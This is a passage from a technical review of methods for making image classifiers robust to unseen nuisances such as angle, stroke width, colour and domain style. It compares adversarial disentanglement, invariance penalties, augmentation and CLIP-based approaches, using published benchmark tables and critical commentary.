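A code can also omit properties that the label does depend on. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed how much information an ordinary classifier leaves unused. It did so with an invertible network, whose output determines the input image exactly. Some of the outputs are the class scores, and the rest, which the classifier does not use, serve as a nuisance code. On ImageNet the network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of a widely used network.

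The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the nuisance code of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network assigned it exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 classes. An approximate version of the procedure also worked on a standard network.

They attribute this to the usual label loss. Once a few features in the class scores *e1* predict the training labels, the loss doesn't push the encoder to move other useful features out of the nuisance code *e2*. They add an adversary that learns to predict the label from *e2*, and they train the encoder to make it fail. Because the network is invertible, the encoder can't delete label information and has to move it into *e1*.

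They tested this on digits with an added clue that revealed the class during training. When the clue was a single pixel that was absent in testing, the adversary, together with a term that stabilizes training, cut the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%. When the clue was a background texture that became random in testing, the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. These errors are still high, but the drops show that part of the failure came from neglected digit shapes. In a two-code model, this is a reason to keep the adversary that reads the nuisance code, even though the classifier never uses that code.

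Invariance penalties may make the neglect worse. In *DivIL*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call a set of features over-invariant if it predicts labels just as well as the full set of invariant features on training data, but less well on test data. A classifier that recognises a 7 only by its top bar would rely on such a set if new images sometimes hid the bar.

To look for this effect, they generated data with eight reliable features and eight whose relation to the label changed between training and testing. They trained small networks with two invariance penalties, IRM and VREx, neither of which uses an adversary. They then set all but a few inputs to zero and measured the size of the resulting code. The networks responded much less to some reliable features than to others. This is weak evidence that the penalties cause harm, because some features were noisier than others, and the main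 experiment measured only penalised networks, so a plain network might also rely on some features more than others.

The proposed remedy adds a contrastive loss that treats an image and a randomly masked copy of it as the matching pair. The printed formula lacks the minus sign before the distances, so code that followed it literally would push the pair apart. The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST's test set, where the colours are reversed, and on grey versions of the digits. Fishr is a third penalty that doesn't use an adversary.

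| Method | Reversed colours | With DivIL | Grey digits | With DivIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 14.2% | – | 70.7% | – |
| IRM | 65.3% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| VREx | 67.1% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| Fishr | 69.2% | 69.3% | 70.4% | 70.4% |

The gains on reversed colours are between 0.1 and 1.1 points. Results varied by about a point between runs, and Wang and colleagues searched over 12 combinations of settings, so the gains could be due to chance. The grey digits are a better test of over-invariance, because a classifier can recognise them only by shape. IRM scored four points below the plain baseline on them, which suggests that it lost some shape information, while Fishr lost almost none. On a language task, the method raised accuracy on unfamiliar texts from 55.5% with IRM to 59.2%, but the contrastive loss without the invariance penalty reached 57.1%.

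### How far the negative results reach

Supporters of adversarial separation can accept all these proofs and still expect the methods to work. The proofs and constructed examples show that an encoder can meet the training objective and fail on new images, but not that training tends to produce such an encoder. Locatello and colleagues say their theorem does not make the task impossible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may tend to learn the true factors instead of a mixture. The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues disappears when class proportions match. The polynomial does not reduce the training loss, so gradient descent is not pushed toward it.

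This reply is sound within its limits, but an encoder could fail at new angles without anything as contrived as the polynomial. It could remove tilt by estimating the angle and compensating for it. Schott and colleagues found that networks tend to predict values inside the training range, so the estimate might stop at 45 degrees. A digit at 55 degrees would then keep 10 degrees of tilt, and one at 65 degrees would keep 20. Because the leak would grow gradually, a classifier might tolerate it at 55 degrees but not at 65. Whether a particular encoder behaves this way has to be measured.

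## Results on held-out angles, stroke widths and colours

Researchers have mostly measured performance on unseen nuisance values with small, simple images, and their tests differ in what they hold out. A program can set the angle, stroke width or colour of a drawn object exactly, which makes it easy to keep chosen values out of training.

| Test | Label | Nuisance in training | Nuisance in testing | What is unseen |
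|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Yale-B | Which of 38 people | Five groups of lighting | The same five groups | Nothing |
| Chairs | Which of 1,393 chairs | Every other viewing angle | The angles in between | New values inside the range |
| Rotated digits | Digit | 0, ±22.5 and ±45 degrees | ±55 and ±65 degrees | New values outside the range |
| Thickened digits | Digit | The same rotated digits | Thinner or thicker strokes | A new kind of nuisance |
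| Colored-MNIST (2022 version) | Digit | Three background colours | Three other colours | New values |
| 3dShapes and MPI3D | Object shape | Half of the object colours | The other half | New values |
| Rotated and coloured digits | Digit | Five angles, three backgrounds | ±65 and ±75 degrees, new backgrounds | New values of two nuisances at once |

Extended Yale-B, a set of face photographs often cited in papers on invariance, doesn't test new lighting. Its 190 training images show each person once under each of five lighting groups (frontal light and light from four corners). Every test image therefore shows a person who appears in the training set under the same kind of light. The test mainly measures how well a network can learn a face from five pictures.

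In their 2019 paper, Jaiswal and colleagues reported 90% accuracy for a baseline network with no penalty, 94% for the two-code method without its adversaries and 95% with them. The four methods in their comparison that used lighting labels all did worse than the baseline, scoring between 82% and 89%.

### Angles beyond the training range

The rotated digits test extrapolation most directly. The last column of the table shows how often a probe recovered the training angle from the code. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

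| Model | Angle labels needed | Training angles | ±55 degrees | ±65 degrees | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | No | 97.4% | 82.6% | 67.4% | 58.6% |
| Two codes without adversaries | No | 97.2% | 82.9% | 68.2% | 40.9% |
| Two codes with adversaries | No | 97.7% | 85.6% | 69.6% | 33.8% |
| Single code with a labelled adversary | Yes | 95.8% | 82.9% | 66.3% | 38.4% |
| Adversarial forgetting | Yes | 99.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 20.1% |

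The second row isolates the effect of the adversaries. The nuisance code and decoder alone raised accuracy by 0.3 points at 55 degrees and 0.8 points at 65. Adding the adversaries raised it by another 2.7 and 1.4 points. The adversaries therefore account for about nine-tenths of the method's gain at 55 degrees and two-thirds at 65, but the total gains are only 3.0 and 2.2 points.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 10,000 test digits, sampling error alone gives each accuracy figure a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points. Accuracy also varies between training runs. Jaiswal and colleagues reported a single figure for each model in 2018, but when the group later ran the variational-bound method five times on the same digits, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points at 55 degrees and 0.9 at 65. The 2.7-point difference at 55 degrees is probably real, but the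 1.4-point difference at 65 is less certain.

Adversarial forgetting did better, scoring 5.6 points above the baseline at 65 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over five runs. Angle labels alone don't explain the gain, because the single code with a labelled adversary also used them and did no better than the baseline. The mask network may explain part of the gain, because it makes the model larger and more flexible. Jaiswal and colleagues didn't compare forgetting with a plain network of the same size, or with a version that had the mask but no adversary.

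The forgetting method's accuracy fell by 26 points between the training angles and 65 degrees, even though a probe could not predict the training angles from its task code. The baseline's accuracy fell by 30 points. Either the angle leaks back into the code at 65 degrees, or the encoder no longer extracts the digit's shape properly. A probe trained on codes of digits at 65 degrees would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published probe result covers only the five training angles.

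Some evidence suggests that the removal of angle information still works at least ten degrees beyond the training range. When Jaiswal and colleagues plotted the codes of digits rotated 55 degrees to either side, the two-code method's task codes formed one cluster per digit, whereas the baseline's codes formed separate clusters by angle. But such plots show only strong patterns, and weaker leakage of angle information could still affect the predictor.

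The Variational Fair Autoencoder has no score at the new angles because its encoder needs an angle label and only accepts labels for angles in the training set.

### Thicker and thinner strokes

The stroke test used the same trained networks. Its strongest setting thickened the strokes with a 4-pixel kernel, adding roughly three pixels to the width of each stroke in a 28-pixel-wide image.

| Change to the strokes | Labelled adversary | Plain baseline | Two codes without adversaries | Two codes with adversaries |
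|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinned, kernel of 2 | 81.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Thickened, kernel of 2 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| Thickened, kernel of 3 | 79.5% | 84.7% | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| Thickened, kernel of 4 | 51.9% | 53.4% | 55.0% | 60.6% |

The two-code method's best result on a new kind of nuisance was on the thickest strokes, where it beat the baseline by 7.2 points, 5.6 of them from the adversaries. The gain was more than twice as large as on the rotated digits, even though the training set had no artificially thickened strokes. The method may have moved the natural variation in stroke width to the nuisance code. If so, it would probably help less with a nuisance that barely varies in training, such as blur in a set of sharp images. At 60.6% accuracy, the classifier would still be too unreliable for most uses.

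The labelled adversary did worse than the baseline at every setting. On the thickest strokes, though, the other three methods trained with angle labels all beat the plain baseline, with accuracies of 54.8% to 58.6%. One of them, a kernel penalty, also beat it on the other two thickened sets. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that earlier methods in general did significantly worse here than their baselines, which is a broader claim than their own figures support. Training with labels for one nuisance can make a classifier worse on another, but it doesn't always.

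The researchers didn't publish a stroke-width test for adversarial forgetting. The method's lead on rotated digits may not extend to stroke width, since its adversary also predicts only the angle.

### Viewing angles between the training angles

The Chairs dataset has 86,366 computer renderings, which show each chair from 31 horizontal angles and two heights. If the angles are spaced evenly around the chair, each test view is about 12 degrees from the nearest training views. The probe classifies the angle as front, back, left or right, and random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

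| Model | Accuracy at the angles in between | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 67% | 70% |
| Two codes without adversaries | 69% | 54% |
| Two codes with adversaries | 74% | 34% |
| Labelled adversary | 68% | 69% |
| Variational bound | 67% | 52% |
| Kernel penalty | 70% | 43% |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 72% | 37% |
| Adversarial forgetting | 84% | 25% |

The adversaries added five points here, more than on the rotated digits, and the decoder added two. The labelled adversary barely reduced leakage, which suggests that its training failed. Its 68% is therefore weak evidence of what removing the angle can achieve. A larger weight or more adversary updates might have changed the result.

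Forgetting roughly halved the baseline's error rate, from 33% to 16%, the largest improvement in any of these tests. It used only the four broad direction labels, so a team may not need exact angles for this kind of test. The uncertainty about the mask network also applies here. A two-layer network is also a weak baseline for telling 1,393 chairs apart, and a stronger one might leave less room for improvement.

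### The 2022 re-test on new colours

In 2022, Zhu and colleagues compared the earlier methods again, adding their own three-part method. Their baseline was VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network much stronger than the two-layer networks used in the digit tests. In their Colored-MNIST, the digits have one of six colours, and the background takes three colours in training and three new ones in testing. The version described earlier instead reverses the link between colour and digit.

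3dShapes contains 480,000 renderings of simple objects in a room, and MPI3D contains about a million photographs of objects on a robot arm. On both datasets, the task was to classify objects by shape when they appeared in held-out colours. Each table cell gives the average accuracy, then the worst-case accuracy.

| Model | Colored-MNIST | 3dShapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 95.1% / 66.2% | 98.9% / 96.9% | 90.1% / 87.9% |
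| Labelled adversary | 93.6% / 63.2% | 97.6% / 94.3% | 86.6% / 82.2% |
| Two-code method | 94.7% / 74.3% | 97.1% / 95.2% | 87.9% / 83.0% |
| Shared and exclusive codes with critics | 94.5% / 80.3% | 97.0% / 96.0% | 88.8% / 82.0% |
| Three-part method | 98.0% / 90.4% | 98.5% / 97.6% | 91.3% / 89.2% |

On Colored-MNIST, the two-code method matched the baseline on average and beat it by 8.1 points in the worst case, well above the variation of about three points between results. A team would therefore have reason to prefer the two-code method only if it cares about performance on its hardest colour.

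On the other two datasets, the two-code method fell below the baseline on both measures, by nearly two points on 3dShapes and by 2.2 and 4.9 points on MPI3D. None of the five earlier methods in the re-test beat the baseline's average on any of the three datasets, or its worst case on 3dShapes or MPI3D. Results on MPI3D varied by two to six points, so the size of the loss there is uncertain, but all five methods scored below the baseline.

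One reason may be that plain networks already handle new colours well when naming a shape. Schott and colleagues found that when a single factor moved outside its training range, networks still predicted the other factors almost as accurately as usual. They also note that the objects and walls in 3dShapes stay in nearly the same place, so a network can predict each property from a fixed part of the image. With the baseline at 98.9%, a penalty can improve the result only slightly and can still remove useful information.

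The three-part method did best on five of the six measures. Its lead over the baseline was large only on Colored-MNIST, where worst-case accuracy rose by 24 points. On MPI3D the lead was about one point, which is less than the variation between results.

Zhu and colleagues' ablation raises doubts about what produced the large gain. Without the contrastive loss, the three-part model still separated its codes by swapping and averaging, but it scored 93.2% on average and 68.0% in the worst case, close to the plain baseline. The gain depended on adding the contrastive loss and training the classifier separately. A plain VGG16 trained in the same two stages would show whether the separation contributes anything, but the researchers didn't include one. The three-part method also had extra information from its specially chosen image pairs.

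### New angles and new colours together

The hardest test in the 2022 paper gives the digits new background colours and also rotates them by 65 and 75 degrees, beyond the 45-degree maximum used in training. The researchers treated rotation as an unknown nuisance, so they gave the three-part method no pairs chosen to show rotation.

| Test angle | Plain baseline | Two-code method | Three-part method |
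|---|---|---|---|
| −75 degrees | 77.0% / 62.3% | 76.0% / 61.1% | 81.0% / 75.3% |
| −65 degrees | 89.7% / 77.5% | 88.8% / 80.0% | 90.8% / 85.7% |
| +65 degrees | 85.8% / 65.8% | 85.4% / 68.2% | 87.3% / 82.3% |
| +75 degrees | 68.3% / 49.9% | 70.2% / 51.1% | 73.2% / 63.3% |

The two-code method and the baseline have the same average accuracy over the four angles, about 80%. The two-code method's worst-case advantage shrinks to about 1 point. The three-part method gains 3 points on average and 13 in the worst case. The baseline was 9 points more accurate at −75 degrees than at +75, so a test that tilts digits only one way can give a misleading result.

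At 65 degrees, averaged over both directions, the plain VGG16 was right about 88% of the time, and the plain two-layer network in the 2018 test was right 67% of the time. This comparison is rough because the images differ, though the coloured digits ought to be harder if anything. But the 20-point gap between networks is far larger than the two or three points that the two-code method added to the small one. The advantage at new angles also disappeared with a better baseline network. A team should therefore improve its ordinary classifier before adding a penalty.

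The 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers all come from the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California and share an author, Wael AbdAlmageed. In each paper, the newest method performed best overall. Researchers naturally spend more effort tuning a new method than its rivals, and the 2020 paper reports a grid search over three loss weights without specifying which images were used to choose their values. But the 2022 results are unflattering to the group's own earlier method, which makes that part of the re-test more credible.

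### Whether lower leakage goes with higher accuracy

If separation works as intended, models with less leakage should do better on held-out values. The Chairs results fit this well. Across the eight models in the table, the correlation between probe accuracy and classifier accuracy is −0.82. It is still −0.81 without the researchers' own two-code and forgetting methods.

The rotated digits fit this pattern less well. Across the seven models with figures for both leakage and accuracy at 65 degrees, the correlation between the two is −0.80, but it weakens to about zero when those same two methods are excluded. The labelled adversary, for example, cut the probe's accuracy from 58.6% to 38.4% but was about a percentage point less accurate than the baseline at 65 degrees.

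This difference fits the earlier argument that removal at the training angles is weaker evidence about angles outside their range than about angles between them. Seven or eight models are too few to establish this, and the models also differ in ways other than leakage.

The leakage figures for the same method can also vary between papers. For the kernel penalty on rotated digits, the probe's accuracy was 53.1% in the 2019 paper and 38.0% in the 2020 paper, although the method's accuracy at the new angles was the same in both. A gap of 15 points between two methods from different papers may therefore reflect how the researchers trained the model or the probe.

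Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches and tested them on new combinations of factors and on values between and beyond those in training. Among models designed to give each factor its own part of the code, better separation correlated with better predictions (0.63), but as a group these models did worse than networks trained directly on the factors. When the researchers gave a predictor an ideal code that separated the factors perfectly even on the test images, the predictor explained at least 99% of the variation. Separation is therefore enough if it holds on new images, but it is hard to learn an encoder that achieves this. None of the 17 approaches used an adversary to remove information, so these results are indirect evidence about the methods here.

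### Comparisons with augmentation

The rotated-digit tables don't include a plain network trained on a wider range of angles, though a program could easily have generated digits tilted by 65 degrees. That angle would no longer be unseen for such a network, but a team that expects steep tilts can add them to its training data with almost no effort.

The 2019 paper also compares the two-code method with training on generated images. On Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, Jaiswal and colleagues used an image generator to produce unusual handwriting for training and even more unusual handwriting for testing. A plain network trained on real images correctly classified 41.4% of the test images. Adding generated images to its training set raised this to 53.5%, and the two-code method trained on the same images reached 55.8%. As with the earlier clothing pictures, most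 of the gain came from the extra images.

Wiles and colleagues, then at DeepMind, ran the largest independent comparison on this kind of data. They tested 19 methods, including a labelled adversary but not the two-code method. Their colour tests were harsher than the 2022 tests because training included only two of the ten object colours in 3dShapes and two of the six in MPI3D. They ran each setting from five random starting points and tried four weights for the adversary.

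Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and networks trained with standard augmentation (random crops and colour changes) performed well most consistently across six datasets with unseen nuisance values. The labelled adversary also ranked consistently well, but it was rarely much better than augmentation. Augmentation benefits from random colour changes because they imitate exactly the nuisance that 3dShapes and MPI3D hold out. Wiles and colleagues found these colour changes essential on both datasets, and found that augmentation worked best when it matched how the images varied.

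The labelled adversary did better here than in the 2022 re-test, where it fell below the baseline on every colour dataset. The harsher split may have left more room for improvement, and the search over weights may have helped. Results also depend on which property is the label. When the researchers swapped the roles on a set of simple drawn shapes, so that networks had to classify the colour of an unseen shape, every method was almost perfect. A good score with one property held out is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do with another, even within the same dataset.

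### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tested larger and newer networks on the same datasets. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets, including 3dShapes and MPI3D. Each network had to name several attributes of an object, such as its size, shape and colour. The researchers varied how many attributes a test object shared with the most similar training object.

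No model did well on any dataset when test objects could have attribute values absent from training. When only the combination of values was new, accuracy usually rose with the number of attributes the test object shared with training objects. For example, a small blue cube is easier to classify if training included small blue balls and large blue cubes than if it included only objects that share one property with it. Uselis and colleagues' finding that variety matters more than the number of images also held on MPI3D.

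The failure on new values matters less when the attribute is a nuisance. A network can hardly answer "purple" if that was never one of its possible answers, but a classifier that names shapes only has to ignore the colour. The study also offers some support for separation by design. Its new architecture, which encourages the network to handle each attribute independently, improved accuracy on new combinations by 23% over standard networks with only 16% more parameters. However, it needs a label for every attribute and uses no adversary.

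In *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025), colour and digit are correlated in training, and the correlation differs between sets of images. Every test digit is white, so the test combines a changed correlation with a new colour. The method learns separate codes for digit and colour, and swapping them between images changes the redrawn digit or its colour as intended. But versions with only the digit code showed that the colour code was unnecessary in some settings. A team can therefore try the digit code alone first and add the colour code only if it improves held-out accuracy.

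*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a newer digit test that varies both rotation and the link between colour and label. The classifier has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but the researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognises every digit can be right only 75% of the time. Because they add the colour after flipping the labels, colour can be the better clue in training. If it disagrees with the label in only 10% of the images, a classifier that uses only colour is right 90% of the time. A score of 74% on this test would be close to the best that shape alone allows, whereas on the 2018 digits it would mean that the classifier had misread about one digit in four.

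## Results on photographs and pretrained models, and alternatives to removal

On small digit images, the adversarial two-code method gained a few points but lost most of that advantage when researchers used a stronger network. Photographs are a harder test because many nuisances vary at once and researchers cannot set each one exactly. Most photograph classifiers also start from an encoder pretrained on a large collection of pictures, which may already handle many kinds of lighting, pose and style. An adversarial penalty is worth adding only if it improves on what the pretrained encoder already achieves.

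### Leave-one-domain-out testing

Researchers usually test photograph classifiers on a held-out domain, where a domain is a group of images from one source or in one style. PACS, for example, contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four domains: paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. In leave-one-domain-out testing, researchers train a classifier on three of the domains and test it on the fourth. They repeat this for each domain and average the four results.

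A domain label is a coarse nuisance label. A sketch differs from a photograph in colour, texture, background and amount of detail, and the label does not separate these differences. On PACS, a domain adversary predicts which of three training domains an image came from. Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras at four locations, is closer to practical use. The held-out location has a background, camera position and lighting that are new to the classifier.

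### Plain training against a domain adversary

By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for this kind of test but had compared them under inconsistent conditions. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common test program with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. They consider a method incomplete without such a rule. Their main finding was that plain training, carefully implemented, did as well as the best methods on every dataset.

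*Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for five of these datasets. VLCS combines four photograph collections, Office-Home shows everyday objects in four styles, and DomainNet has 586,575 images of 345 categories in six styles. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is larger and has a newer design. The last two rows use CLIP, a pretrained model described below.

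| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adversary, ResNet-50 | 83.6% | 78.6% | 65.9% | 46.7% | 38.3% | 62.6% |
| Plain baseline, ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 43.8% | 63.8% |
| Plain baseline, ViT-B/16 | 93.7% | 82.7% | 78.5% | 52.3% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| CLIP without fine-tuning, ViT-B/16 | 96.2% | 81.7% | 82.0% | 33.4% | 57.5% | 70.2% |
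| Prompt disentanglement, ViT-B/16 | 97.8% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 59.3% | 62.7% | 78.7% |

With ResNet-50, the adversary's average was 1.2 points below the baseline's, nearly all of it because of DomainNet. On the other four datasets, the averages differed by less than 0.2 points, and the adversary was ahead on VLCS. These figures give a team no reason to expect a gain from a domain adversary, though they don't show that one usually does harm.

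Newer methods have overtaken the plain baseline. The best ResNet-50 result that Cheng and colleagues list dates from 2024 and averages 68.3%, and the best augmentation method averages 67.9%. SagNet, which they class as feature disentanglement, averages 64.2%, barely above the baseline. Plain fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 reached 72.2%, so changing the network made a bigger difference than any of these methods.

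A domain adversary has nothing to predict if all the training images come from one domain. When researchers trained on one PACS domain and tested on the other three, the classifier trained with the adversary averaged 65.5% accuracy and the plain baseline averaged 66.9%.

### What a pretrained encoder has already seen

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned pictures from the web to give each picture and its caption similar codes. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's code with the codes of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It can therefore handle a new set of classes without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

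CLIP classified 96.2% of PACS images correctly without training on the dataset, but only 33.4% of Terra Incognita images. Cheng and colleagues suspect that CLIP's text embeddings for rare animals such as bobcats are too close to those for common ones such as cats. Whatever the cause, a high zero-shot score on familiar styles does not reliably predict accuracy on specialised images.

The high scores may also not measure performance on unseen domains, because the web pictures used to train these models almost certainly included sketches, cartoons and paintings like those held out in PACS. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which retraining CLIP on natural photographs alone reduced its accuracy on other styles to about that of models trained only on ImageNet.

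### Keeping style in the encoder and out of the classifier

Son and colleagues argue that an adversary can damage a pretrained encoder. CLIP has learned from many styles of picture, and an encoder forced to hide the style may also lose fine details that help it recognise objects. Their method, CLIP-DCA, trains the encoder to recognise styles better and tries to keep style only out of the code used for classification. It works as follows:

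1. A language model that can read images, LLaVA, lists 512 picture styles, such as pixel art. An image generator draws eight pictures in each style, 4,096 in all. The instructions name no class of object, so that style and class do not become linked.
2. LLaVA writes a description of each style.
3. The image encoder gets a second output layer, the domain head, next to the usual class head.
4. On ImageNet photographs, training matches the class head's code to the text code of the correct class name, and penalises correlation between the outputs of the two heads.
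5. On the generated pictures, training matches the domain head's code to the style description. It penalises correlation between the class head's code and both the domain head's code and the description. A further loss adjusts the text encoder to agree with LLaVA's internal representation of the style.

The class head produces *e1* and the domain head produces *e2*. The engineer discards the domain head after training. Written descriptions replace the decoder in determining what *e2* should contain, and a correlation penalty replaces the paired adversaries.

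That penalty is weak, because it can be zero even when each code can be worked out exactly from the other. The paper describes it as the sum of the squared correlations between each entry of *e1* and the same entry of *e2*, whereas the published pseudocode penalises the similarity between the two codes of each image. Both versions are zero if, for example, *e1* has two uncorrelated entries (*a*, *b*) and *e2* has the entries (−*b*, *a*). A team that uses CLIP-DCA should therefore probe the class code for style.

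### How CLIP-DCA performed

Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, including sketches, house numbers, flowers, cars, satellite pictures and tissue slides. They gave each dataset two scores, one for how much its images differ from ImageNet's and one for how much its class names do. The average of the two scores had a correlation of −0.76 with performance after fine-tuning, compared with −0.61 for the class-name score alone and only −0.10 for the image score alone. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from new classes, so the test only partly measures robustness to nuisances.

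To make the test domains less familiar, they also made CLIP partly forget DomainNet before fine-tuning it. They used gradient reversal with an adversary that learned to tell DomainNet pictures from random noise. At the same time, they trained CLIP in the ordinary way on 595,000 captioned pictures to preserve the rest of its knowledge. Zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and the average over the 33 test datasets, which do not include DomainNet, fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Training on the captioned pictures alone accounted for only 1.4 points of the drop in the average. An adversary can evidently erase useful knowledge from a pretrained encoder, though matching pictures to noise is a much harsher goal than matching one domain to another.

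The table shows average accuracy on the 33 datasets, starting from the version of CLIP that had forgotten DomainNet. In the last column, fine-tuning also used the captioned pictures.

| Method | ImageNet only | ImageNet and captions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.5% | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| Domain adversary | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| CLIP-DCA | 48.6% | 52.1% |

CLIP-DCA beat plain fine-tuning by 5.0 points without the captions and by 3.1 points with them. The captions alone improved plain fine-tuning by 5.4 points, so adding them is an easier first step.

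The separation seems to matter. With captions, adding style descriptions without the correlation penalty gave 49.1%, almost the same as plain fine-tuning. Adding the penalty raised this to 50.8%, and the full method reached 52.1%. However, the researchers chose the loss weights by average accuracy on the 33 test datasets. The settings they tried ranged from 49.0% to 52.1%, and the worst did no better than plain fine-tuning. A team that has to tune without the test images would therefore probably see a smaller gain than the published one.

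The evidence that the adversary does harm is weaker than the averages suggest. In the ImageNet-only column it trails plain fine-tuning by 1.1 points, but PACS sketches account for the whole deficit. On those sketches the adversary scored 32.5% and plain fine-tuning 71.1%. Over the other 32 datasets the two methods are level on average. The DomainBed results show much the same pattern, with a large failure on one kind of picture and little difference elsewhere.

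Full fine-tuning can also lose more accuracy than it gains, whichever penalty a team uses. The original CLIP had a zero-shot accuracy of 52.2% on 196 models of car. This fell to 20.0% after plain fine-tuning on ImageNet and to 40.6% with CLIP-DCA. CoOp, which leaves the encoders unchanged and learns only a short input for the text encoder, scored 55.7%.

### Describing the nuisance in words

Prompt disentanglement also leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged. It trains prompts, which are short lists of numbers that the encoders receive along with the image or text. Cheng and colleagues ask the language model GPT-3 what each class looks like in each domain, for example how to recognise a horse in a sketch. GPT-3 then condenses the answers into a description that holds in every domain, such as a description of the horse's overall shape. The method trains one set of image prompts so that the image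 codes match these descriptions, and another set so that the codes match descriptions of the domains.

To keep the domain out of the first code, the software compares that code with the text codes of all the training domains and turns the similarities into probabilities. Training pushes these probabilities to be equal. Like an adversary with random targets, this rewards uncertainty about the domain, but the text codes stay fixed at this stage, so no second network needs updating. But the penalty detects only differences that line up with the text codes, and viewpoint or background can be hard to put into words. The researchers therefore add a stage that changes the style statistics of each image's features in the direction that most hurts the classifier, and trains the prompts on the altered features.

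The final prediction combines both codes. The software compares the domain-specific code of a new image with the average code of each class in each training domain, and gives more weight to the closest matches. A new drawing style may be closer to sketches than to photographs, so knowing the style helps choose the right comparison. The two-code method instead discards its nuisance code.

The method averaged 78.7% on the five datasets, compared with 72.2% for plain fine-tuning of the same kind of network. CLIP-LoRA, a general method that fine-tunes CLIP by training a small number of added weights, averaged 75.6%, so about half of the gain may come from changing CLIP less. An earlier version without the worst-case styles reached 77.8%.

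The language part also helps when there is only one training domain. Used alone, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 88.7% to 90.4% on PACS and from 71.9% to 75.1% on Office-Home. CoOp lowered CLIP's accuracy on PACS to 79.9%.

### Leaving the nuisance in the code and not using it

A classifier can be robust to colour even if its code records colour, as long as the predictor doesn't respond to colour. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, train for this directly with a method called SITAR. It needs no nuisance labels for training, and it can work when the training set has no counterexamples, where the within-label penalties described earlier fail.

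SITAR encodes images with a β-VAE, an autoencoder that adds noise to its code and penalises the information each image puts there. This encourages separate factors to occupy separate entries, though it cannot guarantee it. For each entry *eⱼ* of the code, the software computes

*vⱼ* = |corr(*eⱼ*, *y*)|,

the strength of its correlation with the label, and adds noise in proportion:

*ēⱼ* = *eⱼ* + α · *vⱼ* · εⱼ,

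where εⱼ is random noise with a variance of 1 and α sets the overall amount. If *f* is the predictor, training minimises

L_VAE + L_label(*f(ē)*) + λ · ‖*f(e)* − *f(ē)*‖²,

where L_VAE is the autoencoder's own loss. The last term penalises the predictor for changing its answer when the noise changes the code.

For a linear predictor with a single output and weights *wⱼ*, this last term averages

λα² Σ *wⱼ*² *vⱼ*².

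On a version of Colored MNIST, the entry that controlled colour had a correlation of 0.72 with the label. If an entry for some detail of shape had a correlation of 0.2, the penalty on the colour weight would be 13 times the penalty on the shape weight, because the penalty is proportional to the square of the correlation (0.72² is about 0.52 and 0.2² is 0.04). The predictor can still use colour, but the penalty for using shape is smaller.

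Most of the method's improvement comes from the consistency term. When Pal and colleagues set λ to 0, the method did no better than plain training, even with the noise in place. Their analysis suggests that this is because, for small amounts of noise, the label loss penalises sensitivity roughly in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of the class. That factor is only about 0.01 when the predictor is 99% sure. Adding equal noise to every entry also failed, because it penalised sensitivity to shape as much as sensitivity to colour.

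The columns in the next table give the share of training images in which colour matched the label. In the test images, the usual link between colour and label is reversed. Randomly flipped labels again limit a classifier that uses only shape to about 75% accuracy.

| Method | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 73.8% | 66.7% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| SITAR | 69.9% | 70.2% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

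SITAR loses about four points when colour is uninformative and does far better when colour strongly predicts the label. But these images suit its main assumption that the nuisance correlates more strongly with the label than any useful feature does, because no single property of shape separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In a task where one entry records exactly what the label depends on, SITAR would add the most noise to that entry. The correlation as printed also treats the label as a number, which makes sense for two classes but depends on an arbitrary numbering if there are more.

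The method also depends on successful separation, and earlier experiments showed that separation is unreliable without labels. When the β-VAE's penalty was small, colour information spread over many entries, and accuracy on reversed colours fell to about 10%.

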